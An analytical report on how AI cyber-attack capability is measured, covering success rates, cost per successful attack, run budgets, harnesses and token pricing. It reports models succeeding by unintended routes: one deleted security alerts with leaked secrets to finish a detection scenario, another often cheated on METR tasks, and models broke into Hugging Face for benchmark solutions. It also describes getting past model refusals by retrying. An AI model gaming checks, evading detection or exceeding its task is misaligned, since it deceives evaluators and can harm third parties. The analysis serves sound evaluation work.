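OpenAI uses the average success rate on CVE-Bench to measure consistency, which a model needs to reach OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), every severely harmful incident it reviewed required attackers to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. GPT-5.2-Codex did well in the tests but fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale operations.

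This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's view that a task is practically solved once a success is affordable, even if most runs fail. The same document puts GPT-5.2-Codex's cost per success on Irregular's short challenges at $5.90 to $32.80, depending on the field. By Irregular's reasoning, almost anyone could already carry out those attacks.

The disagreement is mostly about targets where a failed run can alert the defenders, and Irregular accepts that cost matters less for those targets. Suppose each failed run carries a 5% risk of discovery, which ends the operation. An attacker whose runs succeed 90% of the time will get in before discovery more than 99% of the time. If only 10% of runs succeed, that falls to 69%. Consistency matters less when the attacker works on a private copy of the target software, where nobody sees the failures, and Irregular's measure is the better guide in that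 case.

OpenAI's test of consistency is not strict. A model can score 90% by solving every task nine times in ten, or by always solving 90% of the tasks and never solving the rest. The share of tasks solved in all three runs would be about 73% in the first case and 90% in the second, so it would measure consistency more directly.

The evidence that consistency improved between generations is also weak. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI interpreted this as a slightly lower tendency to make errors and a possible sign of High capability. But it ran only 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, three times each, so the difference is about three runs in 102 and could easily be chance. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model passed its thresholds on all three kinds of test. It called this a precaution because good results on these tests are necessary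 for High capability but do not prove it.

The definition of "Critical", the next threshold up, puts less emphasis on consistency. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines it as the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given a general goal. An exploit that takes a hundred runs to find could still qualify, so the number of targets breached at least once and the cost of each breach may be more informative than an average success rate. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

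### When a model succeeds by an unintended route

Every solve rate depends on a check that decides whether a run succeeded. If the check is a hidden flag, a model can pass it by a route the designers didn't plan. GPT-5.2-Codex did this on Leaked Token, one of OpenAI's simulated networks, and OpenAI credited it as the first model to solve that scenario. OpenAI then closed the unintended route, and both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed the patched version.

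The February 2026 card still lists GPT-5.2-Codex's success beside GPT-5.3-Codex's failure, although the two models faced different versions of the network. (The accompanying text attributes the earlier success to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that model is listed as failing in the results.) Without that success, GPT-5.2-Codex would have passed 7 of 15 scenarios instead of 8, and GPT-5.3-Codex's lead would be 33 percentage points instead of 27.

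GPT-5.3-Codex solved two other scenarios in unintended ways, both through a logging service that exposed secrets. In one, which tests whether a model can avoid detection, it set off so many alerts that the scenario blocked it from finishing. It then used the exposed secrets to delete the alerts and took the flag. In the other, it was supposed to recover a password by breaking a faulty form of encryption, but it got the password from the logs. After OpenAI patched both scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex failed the detection scenario but solved the encryption one as intended, so an unintended success does not show whether a model has the skill that a scenario was built to test.

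There is a good case for counting such successes anyway, because attackers take whatever route works and real companies also leave secrets in their logs. OpenAI described both routes as realistic. Counting these runs as failures would make the model look less dangerous than it is and inflate its cost per success.

The case against counting attacks that use other flaws is that evaluators usually want to compare models on the same problem. Wang and colleagues count an attack on ExploitGym only if it uses the flaw that the model was given. They note that real software often contains other flaws that are easier to exploit, and that a model may already have information about some of them in older versions. Defenders also need to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, which they can't learn from a break-in through a different one. And if the weakness is in the evaluator's own equipment, the resulting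 price may not apply to any real target.

Some unintended routes avoid the task altogether. The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which the models were trying to obtain a benchmark's solutions (OpenAI, 2026).

How evaluators treat such runs can determine the result. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated on the tasks, which were not specifically about security. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures reliable.

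### How the success check changes the price

Wang and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the cost per success for the same runs under a loose check and a strict one. The loose check counts a run as a success if the model captured the flag, which it could do only by running code with privileges it should not have had. The strict check also requires an AI judge to conclude from the record of the run that the model used the intended flaw. Each model attempted each of the 898 tasks once. The costs below are each model's average cost per run multiplied by 898 and divided by its number of successes.

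| Model | Flags captured | Successes by the intended flaw | Cost per flag | Cost per intended success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | $351 | $423 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | $148 | $259 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | $543 | $1,303 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | $339 | $436 |

For OpenAI's models, the loose check makes progress look faster. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.4 if every flag counts, but only by a factor of 1.6 if the model had to use the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw in 90 of its 210 captures. Usually, a model that did this had found a more useful flaw near the one it was given. Occasionally, it abandoned the given flaw as unusable and searched for a new one. Much of the improvement therefore came from finding other flaws, which an attacker would value but the strict check excludes.

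For Anthropic's models, by contrast, the cost per success fell more under the strict check (by a factor of 3.0) than under the loose one (1.6). These ratios are much less certain because they rest on a handful of successes. Although its cost per success was lower, Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 under either check. Wang and colleagues found that it often judged a flaw to be unusable and stopped early, which lowered its average cost per run to $3.40, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6.

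To test the AI judges that apply the strict check, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 successful runs and set aside one that neither could decide. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all of the other 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two attacks that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the strict counts for those two models may be slightly too high.

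Cost per success also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and these count as failures even though they don't show that the model was incapable. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in biology, it treats refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model. Doing the same here would distort the cost per success, because adding the 36 refusals to GPT-5.4's 54 intended successes would cut the figure from $423 to $254 even though no additional attack had worked. For this measure, it is better to test a version of the model that does not refuse, or to report the refusals separately.

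The table's cost per flag is the right figure for estimating what it costs to take over a system by any means, and its cost per intended success is the right figure for deciding how urgently to repair a known flaw. The distinction doesn't apply to FrontierCyber, because Irregular defines no attack path in advance.

### Partial success and cost per milestone

The cost per successful attack also depends on how much an attack must achieve to count as a success. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), three AI agents had to reproduce real flaws without seeing the source code and then turn them into working exploits. Their success rates were 64 to 79 percentage points higher for reproducing the flaws than for exploiting them. If a model reproduced a flaw in 90% of its runs and exploited it in 15%, its cost per exploit would be six times its cost per reproduced flaw.

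On a cyber range of 32 steps, a run that stops at step 11 counts as a failure. If every run stops there, the model has no cost per success, however much it improved on its predecessor. An evaluator can instead calculate a cost per milestone by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that reached a given step. Suppose an old model makes ten runs at $50 each. Four reach step 11 and none finishes. A new model also makes ten runs at $50 each. All ten reach step 11 and one finishes. The new model's cost per success is $500, which can't be compared with the old model's because the old model had no successes. But the cost of reaching step 11 fell from $125 to $50. These milestone costs include money spent after step 11. Excluding it would be more exact, but requires a record of spending at each step.

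It makes more sense to measure the cost of reaching milestones that are useful to an attacker, such as control of a first machine, than the average cost per step. A simple average would treat an easy opening move as equal to the hardest part of the attack, and a model that found a shortcut might complete the attack while getting credit for few steps. Unfinished work can also have value. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could turn a model's partial exploit into a working one.

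ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, gives credit for partial progress. According to OpenAI, it checks for 16 capabilities on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The score pools everything the model demonstrated in five runs, so it can be higher than the score of any single run, and a price based on it should include the cost of all five. ExploitGym gives credit only for running unauthorised code. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. The two tests use different flaws, so partial credit doesn't explain all of the gap between their scores.

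## The budget and tools given to each run

The spending limit on each run affects both the success rate and the cost per success. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of runs after spending $1 and in another 10% after spending $10, while the remaining runs continue until they reach the limit and fail. With a $1 limit, every run costs $1, the success rate is 10%, and each success costs $10. With a $10 limit, the success rate rises to 20%, but the average run costs $9.10 and each success costs $45.50.

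If an evaluator tests an older model at the $1 limit and its successor at the $10 limit, the successor could appear twice as capable and four and a half times as expensive, even if the two models were identical.

A spending limit that is too low can make a solvable task look impossible. Suppose half of all runs succeed, but only after spending $10. A success then costs $20 on average with a $10 limit, but no run succeeds with a $5 limit. After 20 failures at $5 each, the evaluator has spent $100 and would estimate, using the rule of three, that a success costs at least $33. This is more than the actual cost of $20 because the estimate applies only to runs with a $5 limit.

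### When to abandon a run

An attacker who can choose the run limit will want the one with the lowest cost per success. If the model that succeeds at either $1 or $10 is run 100 times, the first dollar of each run costs $100 in total and brings ten successes, at $10 each. Continuing the other 90 runs to $10 costs another $810 and brings ten more successes, at $81 each. The attacker therefore spends much less per success by stopping every unsuccessful run at $1 and starting a new one.

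Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) solved the general problem in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. They studied programs that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time to find it. In terms of cost, let *F*(*t*) be the share of runs that succeed by the time they have cost *t*, and let *C*(*t*) be the average cost of a run with a limit of *t*. Then:

cost per success at limit *t* = *C*(*t*) / *F*(*t*)

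Luby and colleagues proved that someone who knows *F* should use the same limit for every run, the one that makes this ratio smallest. Varying the limit between runs can't lower the average cost further.

An attacker facing a new target doesn't know *F*. For this case, "Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms" proposes runs with limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in which each limit is half as common as the next smaller one. The expected cost of this schedule exceeds the lowest possible cost by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of that lowest cost. No schedule chosen without knowing *F* can guarantee a substantially better result.

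Whether restarting lowers the cost per success depends on how the chance of success changes during a run. If every extra dollar brings the same chance of success, all spending limits give the same cost per success. Short limits are better when a model that has not succeeded early is usually stuck, and long limits are better when the model needs to do a lot of groundwork before it can succeed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long run with several short ones on five sets of tasks outside security. On TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks, splitting the largest budget among ten runs raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%. Newer models generally benefited less from the split, and on 12 hard mathematics problems the three newest models tested did better with a single long run. If the same is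 true of attacks, the run limit that gives the lowest cost per success will tend to rise with each generation, so a limit that suits an old model may be too short for its successor.

### The cheapest limit in security tests

AISI and Irregular have measured how cost per success changes with the run limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on models released through November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the limit grew, then rose again. AISI had expected this, because a very short run rarely succeeds, while a very long one may continue after the model has made a mistake it can't recover from. To avoid overestimating the cost of an attack, AISI suggests finding the limit at which the cost per success is lowest.

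The token limit with the lowest cost per success may be far too low to show everything a model can do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling, to 4 million tokens, would roughly double the success rate. The second would raise it by only about half, while failed runs that used the whole limit would again cost twice as much. Cost per success would therefore be lowest at around 4 million tokens, even though the success rate was still rising at 50 million.

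Long runs are still affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A full test costs much more because evaluators need many tasks and repeated runs.

AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. With so few runs, the lowest point on a cost curve is likely to be partly the result of luck, so an evaluator who picks it will report a minimum that is too low on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the budget limit from one group of runs and measuring the cost per success on another.

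Evaluators can measure success at lower budget limits without repeating the test if they record spending throughout each run. They count a run as a failure if it had not succeeded by the time its spending reached the lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with an 80-cent limit on Cybench, a set of 40 contest challenges. Success rose with the budget, but by very different amounts for different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result barely changed because its original limit was already so low that there was little spending to remove. This method can't show what would have happened if a run had continued for longer. It also assumes that the model would have acted the same way under the lower limit, which may be wrong if the harness shows the model how much of its budget is left.

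### Results on The Last Ones

The token limit on each run matters most in long attacks. AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. A run can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later reported 3 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten runs each, chance could explain the differences between these counts.

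According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, so every model would have scored zero with a limit of 10 million. AISI used that limit for all its runs with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million, so comparisons between generations at the larger budgets rest on less evidence for the older models.

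AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. Ten runs without a success suggest that a complete attack would cost at least about $300 at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so the cost could be lower at a higher limit.

Ten runs of Mythos Preview could use at most a billion tokens, or 100 million each. That works out to no more than about 330 million tokens per success for the first version and 170 million for the newer one. A larger limit might not have helped the newer version much. AISI had expected the first version to improve beyond 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average progress levelled off before that limit, without reaching all 32 steps.

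### AISI's 2.5-million-token limit and the pace of progress

A low run limit can also make progress between generations look slower than it is. AISI tracks this progress with a time horizon like METR's, but requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. To keep results comparable, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

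A fixed token limit understates newer models' abilities, and can hide much of their improvement, because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. The limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes little difference to older models that couldn't have completed them anyway.

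AISI repeated the analysis with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the leading models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, although AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

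AISI had reason to keep the low limit, because without it the newest models succeed too often for their time horizons to be calculated. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task in the suite at that point was estimated to take an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably relies on extrapolation.

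A low limit has a less predictable effect on cost per success. It stops some runs that would have succeeded later, which raises the measured cost per success, but it also lowers the cost of every failure. The measured fall in cost between two generations could therefore be too large or too small.

### Reasoning effort and memory

Developers let users set a model's reasoning effort, which is how much it reasons before it acts. More reasoning may help the model choose its next command, but it uses more tokens. How this affects a test depends on how the evaluator limits each run. If the limit is in turns, as in Irregular's tests, a model can reason longer without losing turns, and the extra tokens count only toward the cost. If the limit is in tokens, as in AISI's, more reasoning leaves fewer turns. If the limit is in dollars, a price cut gives the model a longer run, so it can appear more capable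 when only its price has changed.

McFadyen and colleagues set every model to high reasoning effort in their main experiment and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the harness called the model. Evaluators who leave each model on its default setting may be comparing different levels of effort.

Long runs also depend on how the harness handles memory. The record of a long attack soon exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Many harnesses therefore use context compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the older part of the record. McFadyen and colleagues compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. If the model rereads a record of about 100,000 tokens on every turn, a run of 100 million tokens lasts only about a thousand turns.

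Without compaction, raising the run limit may achieve little because the context window fills up first. If compaction summarizes the earlier work poorly, the model can lose a password it found or repeat a failed approach. A new harness with better compaction could therefore lower the cost per success without any change in the model. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain from longer runs came from the harness, but it found that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of harness, which suggests that the models themselves had improved.

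### Tools, web access and safeguards

An evaluator who changes the harness between generations can't attribute the whole difference in results to the new model. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with its predecessor has the same problem. Even small changes to the harness can affect the cost per success. A harness that ends a run when the model starts repeating itself can save the rest of that run's budget. One that doesn't let the model give up may produce a few more successes, but it makes hopeless runs more expensive.

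Web access can help a model learn about unfamiliar software, as it would help a real attacker, but on a public contest challenge the model may just find a published solution. Searches can also cost money. *Beyond Success Rate*, which tested defensive work, counted fees for web searches and internet address lookups as part of each run's budget. In that test, spending more and using tools more did not meaningfully improve results.

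Safeguards can also change both the success rate and the cost. If an evaluator tests an old model with safeguards on and a new one with them off, some of the apparent progress may come from fewer refusals. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests with the cyber safeguards off. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is evidence of a large increase in ability, but not of what the public could do with the versions on sale.

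Removing or avoiding safeguards is often easier with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The cost per success for the model as released should include those refused attempts, because a user would pay for them too.

### How much a small budget can improve an agent

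Attackers can also spend money improving the harness or the model before they use it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested what attackers could achieve with eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. It used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 36 challenges from a contest for high school students. With a limit of 20 turns, the model succeeded on 58% of single runs.

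Wei and colleagues tried five ways to improve this result. They repeated failed runs, allowed more turns, had the model revise its instructions after each failure, trained it on its own successful runs, and had it redesign the workflow in its harness. None of these methods used a stronger model or human advice. Revising the instructions worked best. Within the $36 budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

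Part of that gain comes from a change in scoring, because the 58% is an average success rate and the higher figure counts tasks solved at least once. Repeating identical runs raises the higher figure without lowering the cost per success. But revising the instructions solved more tasks than plain repetition with the same number of attempts, and each revision required only one extra call to the model, so it probably did reduce the cost per success.

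When Wei and colleagues allowed more turns, the model often got stuck repeating the same command. Training it on just 33 successful runs improved its results on new tasks, but longer training made its attempts less varied and reduced the benefit of retries. The researchers had also removed the harness's option to give up, which probably made failures more expensive.

Retries and revised instructions help little when the attacker can't reset the target, as with a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. For such cases, Wei and colleagues measured success on a single attempt. With only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which usually takes more computing power, so a small budget achieves less.

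This experiment used a model that is weak by current standards, so the size of the gain may not apply to newer ones. It still shows that a cost per success measured with one fixed harness can overstate the cost to an attacker who is willing to make simple changes. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of runs and turns until the results stop improving, and publish evidence that they have done so.

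### Equal conditions or the best conditions for each model

Evaluators can compare two models under the same conditions or give each model the conditions that suit it best. For tracking progress, McFadyen and colleagues favour using the same procedure and the same wide range of budgets, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the model. But a shared harness designed around an older model may hold back a newer one.

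Giving each model its best conditions is closer to what a competent attacker would do, but the result then also depends on how hard the evaluator works. A developer who spends weeks tuning the harness for a new model but reuses old results for its predecessor will overstate the improvement. A fair comparison of this kind requires similar effort on both models.

Even with the same tasks and harness, the spending limit on each run can change which model has the lower cost per successful attack. Suppose an older model succeeds on 10% of runs once it has spent $1, and on no more after that. A newer model succeeds on 5% of runs at $1 and on another 60% at $10. Raising the limit from $1 to $10 makes the newer model the cheaper one per success.

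| Run limit | Older model: success rate | Older model: cost per success | Newer model: success rate | Newer model: cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $10 | 5% | $20 |
| $10 | 10% | $91 | 65% | $14.69 |

The newer model costs twice as much per success as the older one at the $1 limit, but about a sixth as much at the $10 limit. If each model runs at whichever limit gives it the lower cost per success, the newer one costs $14.69 and the older one $10. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore save money by using the older model and stopping each run at $1. The newer model is much better for an attacker with only one chance, because it succeeds 65% of the time at the $10 limit.

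Readers can make all these comparisons if evaluators publish how much each run had cost when it succeeded or ended. The average number of tokens in successful runs is not enough, because it leaves out the tokens spent on failed runs, which are the part of the cost that depends most on the run limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of AISI's contest-style security tasks, did so more reliably, and used fewer output tokens on the tasks they solved. But their measure of efficiency, like the cost of a successful run, excludes failures.

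## What the cost figure contains

If every token has the same price, an evaluator can break the cost per success into three parts:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per run ÷ success rate

A new model generation can change the price per token, the number of tokens used per run, and the success rate. For example, the developer might double the price per token, while the new model uses 60% fewer tokens per run and raises the success rate from 20% to 50%.

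| | Old model | New model | New model at the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per run | 2 million | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost per run | $10 | $8 | $4 |
| Success rate | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $50 | $16 | $8 |

The cost per success falls to 32% of its old value at the prices customers pay, and to 16% at constant prices. The first figure is the relevant one for what an attacker pays today. The second is a better guide to how much more efficient the model became, because it excludes the developer's price increase.

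The effect of using fewer tokens is harder to separate from the effect of succeeding more often. Successful runs usually stop early, so a higher success rate tends to reduce the average number of tokens per run. The number of tokens per success combines both effects, and in this example it falls from 10 million to 1.6 million.

### New, cached and output tokens

Real price lists have several prices per model. An agent rereads the record of its run on every turn. To avoid processing the same text each time, developers let customers store the processed text in a cache and charge much less when the model reads it back. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most of Anthropic's models.

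Most of the tokens in a long attack are cached. AISI's runs of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each. They would have cost at least $500 at the model's normal input price of $5 per million tokens, and $50 if every token had been billed at the cached price of 50 cents per million, so the great majority must have been cached.

The harness affects how much of the record the model can read at the lower cached price. If a command takes longer than five minutes, a five-minute cache may expire before the model's next turn. With Claude Fable 5.1, reading a cached record of 100,000 tokens costs 2.5 cents, but processing and storing it again costs $1.25. Very long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists double the input price and 1.5 times the output price for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, so a harness that summarizes the record before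 it reaches that length avoids the surcharge.

Developers also discount slow service and charge extra for fast service. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of some models if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours for each response. The discount is of little use to an agent that needs each response before it can take its next step, since a run of a thousand turns could take 2,000 hours. The fast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs twice the standard price. Standard prices are therefore the natural choice for a published comparison.

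### OpenAI's list prices since GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI's prices have gone up and down over the past year. The table shows them in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives each model's cost for the same hypothetical run, with 9.5 million cached tokens and 500,000 new ones read and 100,000 written. This cost leaves out the fees for storing text and for long prompts.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the same run |
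|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14 | $3.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 | $5.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 (assumed) | $30 | $10.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at launch | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $10.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol from 21 August 2026 | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $7.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $19.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $11.80 |

The series starts with the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex*, which OpenAI also charged for GPT-5.3-Codex. The same run costs nearly five times as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.2-Codex, so Astra has a lower cost per success only if it uses less than about a fifth as many tokens per success.

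OpenAI has justified its price increases partly by pointing to lower token use. It said that GPT-5.4 cost more per token than GPT-5.2 because it was more capable, but needed fewer tokens for many tasks. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) describes that model as more expensive but "much more token efficient". OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate on ExploitGym than GPT-5.6 Sol, with substantially fewer output tokens. These results don't show whether each success became cheaper, because the cost of a run also depends on input tokens.

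List prices doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, as in the first example. In the ExploitGym results of Wang and colleagues, the cost per intended success still fell from $423 to $259, a factor of 1.6. If their costs follow the list prices, GPT-5.5's figure would have been about $130 at GPT-5.4's prices. The improvement at constant prices would then be a factor of about 3.3, twice the improvement an attacker would see.

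Prices also change when the model doesn't. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by about 80%. Any attack that Luna could already carry out then cost about a fifth as much. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) named competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of price pressure. The price of Sol, the most capable model in the family, fell three weeks later under a promotion that AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said would last until at least 21 November. OpenAI's later price lists gave the end date as 30 November.

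The date of the price list can therefore change a comparison between generations. The hypothetical run costs 1.9 times as much with GPT-6 Astra as with Sol at Sol's launch price, but 2.5 times as much as with Sol at its promotional price. If Astra used half as many tokens per success as Sol, in the same proportions, its cost per success would be 5% lower than Sol's at the launch price and 25% higher than Sol's at the promotional price.

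A headline price can also be a poor guide to the cost of a run. The input and output prices of GPT-6.2 Astra are 20% lower than those of GPT-6 Astra, but the same run costs 39% less because OpenAI cut the cached price by 60%.

Uneven price changes like this can also make the result of a constant-price comparison depend on which price list the evaluator chooses. Suppose one model reads 10 million cached tokens per success and writes 100,000 tokens, while another reads 5 million and writes 180,000. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the second model is cheaper, at $14 against $15. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the first is cheaper, at $8 against $9.20. An evaluator can show whether the choice matters by making the comparison with both lists.

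### Anthropic's cheaper cache and its new tokenizer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the model still cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but that Anthropic had cut the price of rereading processed (cached) text by 75%, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. This reduces the cost of the hypothetical run in the table above from $19.50 to about $12.40.

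The new model also used more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, measured the average cost per task in its index of general abilities, which is not a security test. At the highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 cost customers $3.76 per task, 20% more than the $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and at constant prices, without the cheaper cache, it would have cost about $5.16 per task, 64% more than Fable 5.

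At one effort setting below the maximum, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task, less than Fable 5 at its maximum, and scored 65 on the index instead of 66. A developer could truthfully report either a rise or a fall in cost between these two models depending on the effort setting, so the setting needs to accompany the price.

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had the same list prices as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic changed the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Anthropic said that the same input could now produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. The same input could therefore cost up to 35% more at the same price per token.

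This also makes token counts a misleading measure of efficiency. If Opus 4.7 used 20% more tokens per success than Opus 4.6, it might have read and written more text, or less text split into smaller pieces. If the increase were the full 35%, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would cover only as much text as 1.85 million of the old tokens. A test that gives both models the same token limit may therefore let the newer one process less text.

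Evaluators can correct for this by counting the same text with both tokenizers. Willison (2026) offered a tool for this in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, and described Opus 4.7 as apparently the first Claude model to change its tokenizer. An evaluator could run such a tool on a sample of logs from the security test. The sample has to come from the test itself because the increase varies with content, and may be different for an attack's code and program output than for ordinary prose. Comparisons between two later Claude models should need no correction if both use the new tokenizer.

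Other changes besides the tokenizer affected how many tokens Opus 4.7 used. Anthropic said that the model reasoned more at higher effort settings, especially late in a long task, but used fewer tokens overall on an internal coding test. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Costs rose by 12% to 27% for customers who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, except on short prompts. These are the costs customers paid in practice, but their tasks may also have changed, so the increase doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

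### Assumed prices for unreleased models

Evaluators often test a model before its release, when it has no list price. To report a cost in dollars, they have to assume a price. They can use the predecessor's price, the price the developer plans to charge, or the price of a similar model already on sale.

OpenAI used GPT-5's prices to calculate the cost per success in its GPT-5.2 card. This makes the results easier to compare with GPT-5's but doesn't show what GPT-5.2's customers would pay. OpenAI listed GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens, while GPT-5.1-Codex, from the generation in between, cost $1.25. If GPT-5 also cost $1.25, GPT-5.2's customers paid 40% more per input token than the card assumed.

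A planned price is more useful for estimating what customers will pay. OpenAI announced the prices of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, a day before API access went on sale. But a developer can change the planned price between the test and the release, or cut it soon afterwards. If evaluators publish the assumed price and the token counts, readers can recalculate the cost once the real price is known.

Assumptions also matter for models with restricted access. OpenAI's November 2026 price list includes GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved security customers, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic listed Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to selected customers, at the same $10 and $50 as the public Fable 5.1.

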